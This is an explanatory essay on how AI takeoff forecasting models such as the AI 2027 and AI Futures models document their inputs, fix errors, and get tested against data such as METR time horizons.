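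Ecologists have a standard format for describing simulations of animal and plant populations, the ODD protocol ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"), which dates from 2006. The modeller first describes the model's purpose, its variables and the order in which the program updates them, then the ideas behind the design, and finally the starting values, the input data and the equations of each part. The description should be complete enough for someone else to write the program from scratch.

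Takeoff modellers also need to record the status of each parameter, because many are guesses. A single label is often not enough. For example, Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for uplift combines survey data, a correction and a final adjustment based on judgement. Because he published each step, a reader who accepts the correction but not the final adjustment can use 3.5 months instead.

### Mismatches in the AI 2027 timelines forecast

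In 2025, titotal compared the write-up of the AI 2027 timelines forecast with its roughly 300 lines of code and a widely shared graph, and found that the three did not match.

One mismatch between the write-up and the code was in the version of the model that Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, which starts with the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The write-up described a logistic curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found no such curve in the code. Each forecaster had instead entered his own range of dates. Lifland and Jurkovic also reported that changing the curve's ceiling had little effect on the result, but they tested only ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25. All of those curves eventually reach the target score of 1.5, whereas a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach it and so would give no date.

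titotal first called this a falsehood, because he thought the write-up had left out the dates that the forecasters entered. He then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought that the text implied the curve had determined them. Lifland told him that the curve had informed the dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo also explained that the RE-Bench step was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons, and that the model might be better without it. A record of changes would have told readers this from the start.

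Some of the other inconsistencies were smaller. A later step in the same model assumed that time horizons were doubling every three months, but the simulation had already reached that doubling time eight doublings earlier. In an accelerating run, the doubling time would have fallen to little more than a month by the later step. The program also seemed to start from the current date, and titotal worried that the same code would give a different forecast on a different day.

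A more costly error was the bug in the interpolation of uplift. Lifland had meant to interpolate the logarithm of (uplift − 1), but the code interpolated the logarithm of uplift. As the AI Futures Project later explained, his median values were about 1.1 for the present and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Halfway between them, the code gave

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

instead of the intended

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

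Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later said that it plausibly would. Correcting the formula delayed the model's median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

The AI Futures Project advertised a reward for finding errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After all the corrections, including a few of the project's own, Lifland's median in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project considers such corrections normal in a young field, and other researchers could find the mistakes only because the code was public. But for anyone who had relied on the original forecast, the corrections mattered more than most disagreements about parameters.

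The widely shared graph, an accelerating curve through METR's time horizons in a sidenote to the AI 2027 scenario, was not produced by the model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. That difference alone moves the date for reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold by nine months, before counting any speed-up from automated research. The original graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, although including them makes the fit look worse.

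Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the scenario's text, called the curve AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo shared a version that included a newly tested AI system and said the result was consistent with the forecast, but warned that it was far too early to judge. The curve was only a rough sketch, so its agreement with new data was no evidence for the model. titotal reports that Lifland then plotted the sketch beside simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the sketch did not represent those runs.

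The June 2025 revision appeared on the website without an announcement, after titotal had written most of his critique of the old version. It added equations for research labour and accumulated research, which were the most complicated part of the new model. Titotal decided not to examine them because the write-up did not yet list or explain most of them.

### Three meanings of "doubling time"

Even a published equation can give different dates if its author doesn't define the inputs precisely. Li and colleagues show this for the equation in which AI does all the research and software improves ever faster. They set ε, which determines how strongly growth accelerates, to 0.39. A "doubling time of 4.5 months" can then have three meanings:

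| What takes 4.5 months | Starting growth rate per month | Actual first doubling | 100-fold improvement | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling if the same absolute amount were added each month | 22% | 2.7 months | 9.6 months | 11.5 months |
| Doubling if the percentage growth rate stayed constant | 15% | 3.9 months | 13.9 months | 16.7 months |
| The actual first doubling | 13.5% | 4.5 months | 15.8 months | 19.0 months |

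The first reading divides 1 by 4.5 to get the starting growth rate, and the second divides the natural logarithm of 2 by 4.5. Growth then speeds up under both readings, so the first doubling takes less than 4.5 months. The third reading sets the growth rate so that the first doubling takes exactly 4.5 months.

The dates when the curve reaches infinity differ by seven and a half months, although the equation and the stated doubling time are the same. Li and colleagues explain the three readings of the doubling time in a box and use the second throughout. AI 2027 used the third, since its 4.5 months was the length of the first doubling. A modeller who copied that figure into an equation that uses the second reading would make the initial growth too fast.

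When improvements arrive at random, their size also affects the average time to the first doubling. Under the second reading, that time is four months if each improvement is 1%, four and a half months if each doubles the quality of the software, and 15 months if each multiplies it by ten. The last figure is the longest because quality doesn't change until the first improvement arrives, which takes the software far past a doubling.

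"Time horizon" also has more than one meaning. The AI Futures Project counts a task as completed only if the AI works as fast as a typical person on the project who does similar tasks, and uses no more than a proportionate share of the computing power. METR sets no such limits. The project thinks this has made little difference to METR's measurements so far, but expects it to matter more as AI gets better at turning extra resources into better results. If it does, anyone who compares the project's threshold with METR's measurements will expect the milestone too early.

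### Labelled inputs

A preprint from November 2026 shows how a modeller can make the status of each input clear. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. While the pause lasts, both countries keep adding chips, so a country that secretly resumed development would catch up with the frontier sooner and leave its rival less time to respond. The paper's table of inputs gives a status for each number. Some of the entries are:

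| Status | Input | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement taken from the AI Futures Project | Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months |
| Judgement taken from the AI Futures Project | Time for a follower to catch up with a paused leader | 12 months |
| Assumed | Doubling time of computing power | 6 months |
| Fitted | Knowledge added by safety research | 0.086 per month |
| Implied by the model | Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader's ideas | 81% |

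Without the table, a reader might mistake the fitted and implied values for measurements. The safety figure has six decimal places in the original (0.086116), but Gan fitted it to another judgement from the AI Futures Project, that regulation would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan explains in the table's notes that these targets are judgements used for illustration. Gan also repeats the main results for a 36-month takeoff, provides a web page that runs the model, and discloses that Claude wrote the simulation code under the author's direction.

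The paper also shows how a guess can pass from one model to the next. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months, until the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to below 6.89 months. The 12-month starting value is the AI Futures Project's judgement. If it were six months and nothing else changed, the agreement would fail on the first day. Quoting the 18.9 months without the table would make the figure sound far better supported than it is.

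When a guess passes from one model to another, it can also look as if the two models confirm it independently. Gan's paper and the AI Futures Project's work both include an 18-month takeoff, but the figure comes from the same judgement. Similarly, Li and colleagues take their returns to research from Chan and colleagues, who took them from Ho and Whitfill. If each paper names the original source, readers can count it once.

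The AI Futures Model's website lets readers enter their own parameters and has a diagram that links to an explanation of each part of the model. However, a site that always runs the newest version cannot reproduce an older forecast, so the project also has to keep the code and inputs of each version. Inputs can also become outdated. Halstead noted in August 2026 that the model's projections of computing power and staff dated from the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more spending on data centres.

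Explicit inputs also help critics find the cause of a disagreement. The AI Futures Project describes how Kokotajlo examined a forecast he strongly disagreed with, made by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI. He traced the difference to Sanders's estimate that running transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution) would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high, and the two could then discuss that number instead of the forecast date.

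### The model's output and the author's forecast

Most forecasters adjust a model's results before publishing their own date. The AI 2027 timelines forecast included an adjusted version, described as accounting for geopolitics and the economy. titotal found no further information about the adjustment, so he left it out of his critique.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published its model's forecasts alongside Lifland's adjusted ones. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which he thought could make a substantial difference within a year or more. Readers who disagree with his adjustments can use the model's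 figures instead.

In August 2026 Halstead wrote his adjustment for the takeoff as a set of rules. He measures takeoff from an Automated Coder to AI that matches the top experts in virtually all cognitive work. Each simulated takeoff gets a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, to allow for faster hardware research and production. In a quarter of the runs, the takeoff also has a minimum length of six months, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. Finally, he reweights the runs to match his own dates for an Automated Coder. The numbers in these rules are guesses, but another researcher could apply the rules to the same runs and get the same result.

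Keeping a model's output separate from the forecaster's adjustments also matters when the forecasts are graded. If Lifland's adjusted date of 2030 for a superhuman coder turns out to be closer than the AI 2027 model's December 2028, the credit should go to his judgement, not to the model.

### Testing a model on data it has not seen

Validation requires data that the modeller did not use to set the parameters. The modeller can wait for new data or set aside some of the historical data for this purpose.

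METR's time horizons allow a small test of assumed doubling times. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic discussed doubling times of 7, 4.5 and 3.5 months. The newest system in their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's enlarged task set. From that starting point, the three doubling times give horizons of about 3, 6 and 10 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out almost a year later. METR's estimate of 12 hours counts against the slowest rate, but its interval is too wide to separate the other two.

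At 80% success, the horizon instead grew somewhat more slowly than the forecasters' doubling time of 4.5 months implies. This is the fairer test because they forecast the 80% horizon, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. A forecaster who hadn't specified the success rate beforehand could have reported whichever result looked better.

Forecasters can test a model without waiting for new data by running it backwards, which they call backcasting. In one such test, titotal applied the AI 2027 speed-up formula to past years. Because of the interpolation error, the formula put uplift in 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down at the time.

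To test the corrected formula, the AI Futures Project collected six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research, before looking at what the formula gave. The corrected curve matched these estimates much better than the uncorrected one. The test is weak because the estimates were judgements and two of the six people were Lifland and Kokotajlo.

The correction also changed how well the model reproduced past time horizons. The exponential version had fitted METR's data fairly well and the accelerating version poorly, but after the correction the accelerating version fitted much better and the exponential one worse. The project acknowledges that it was lucky, because it had not run this test before publication. It gives less weight to the oldest systems, since METR measured them with a different kind of task. This weighting is reasonable, but it makes the test easier to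 pass.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project grades the AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If an indicator takes 16 months to rise as far as it did in 12 months of the scenario, reality is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. The project put the pace at about 65% for 2025, and wrote in April 2026 that an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 at that rate. In August it raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

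The project also changed what it counted, so the increase does not necessarily mean that progress sped up. It removed benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and computing predictions for late 2025, and it left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. It also replaced a single estimate of how much AI speeds up research with separate estimates for public and internal systems.

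Two of the remaining indicators were hard to interpret. Research uplift had a much lower pace than the others, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Actual uplift is behind the scenario, but some of the gap was there from the beginning. For public concern about AI, the chosen survey showed no progress. The project called this its biggest error and wondered whether it should have picked another measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that the forecasters mostly meet people who care about AI, and trusted the survey more. One of the forecasters then suggested that the project should perhaps have left public concern out of the pace calculation, since public attention does not make AI improve faster.

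The choice of indicators and averaging method can shift the forecast by months. In a made-up example, four indicators move at 95%, 90%, 80% and 75% of the predicted pace and a fifth does not move. The average is 68% and the median is 80%. Without the fifth indicator, the average is 85%. If the scenario's remaining time to an Automated Coder is lengthened to match the slower pace, these three figures give dates from spring to autumn 2027. The project could avoid choosing after the results are known by fixing the indicators and the averaging method before each period begins.

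Some predictions can't be measured as a pace of progress, so a single percentage for the whole scenario doesn't show whether they were right. In the scenario, China had consolidated its AI projects and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but the project found no sign of this. The scenario also put Chinese AI about six months behind the leading American company, which the project considers roughly right.

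### How the forecasts have changed

Later data can show that a model's inputs were wrong without testing its equations. The Full Takeoff Model's equations have stayed the same, but its date moved from around 2040 to around 2030 because, according to the AI Futures Project, some of Davidson's key parameters were far off.

The AI Futures Project has moved its own forecasts both earlier and later. The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder, with the model's unadjusted output in brackets where the project reported it separately.

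| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 (model: 2029) | mid-2032 (model: late 2030) | New equations |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth of time horizons and, for Kokotajlo, a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | little change | little change | Two new methods and several corrections |

In 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. His later median of mid-2032 was for an Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to build. His forecast for the same milestone must therefore have moved by more than the difference between the two dates.

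The AI Futures Project began its April update from medians of late 2029 and early 2032, each slightly earlier than the adjusted December forecasts, and did not explain the difference. It did list its reasons for the larger change made in the update, including the move to METR's new task set and the results of three newly evaluated AI systems.

The forecasting question became clearer in August, and the dates given since then exclude delays such as government restrictions. The project's supplementary material had previously implied that the dates allowed for such delays, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed that the dates excluded delays. Anyone comparing the August dates with earlier ones has to take these differences into account.

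A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable, because anyone who expects to move a date later next time should move it now. The dates moved later in December and earlier in April, which is consistent with this, but there are too few revisions to show whether the forecasts are biased. Both medians moved by about two years between December and April, which suggests that differences of a few months between published medians mean little. The project has since updated the August dates.

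### What early success shows about takeoff

If events stay close to a model's predictions until AI automates coding, that would support its assumptions about the growth of computing power, time horizons and coding uplift. It would provide much less support for the model's predictions about the takeoff, which depend on parameters that will have had little effect by then.

Two models, one with a return to research of 0.8 and the other 1.386, could both match today's software growth but differ by almost three years on how long a hundredfold improvement takes after full automation.

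The evidence from a successful early prediction can be expressed as a change in probability. Suppose that a researcher gives a fast takeoff a 40% chance, and that the observed progress had a 60% probability if takeoff will be fast and a 50% probability if it will be slow. The researcher's probability of a fast takeoff then rises to

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 44%.

Even ten indicators that all came out as predicted would add little if they all followed from the same growth rate.

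Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speeds than on the arrival date of an Automated Coder. He expected little evidence about takeoff speeds in the following year, and thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values.

The AI Futures Project made such a change to the equations in August 2026, when it added training time. This made simulated takeoffs slower, although grading AI 2027 had revealed nothing wrong with this part of the model. The project warned that there might be similar omissions it had not thought of.
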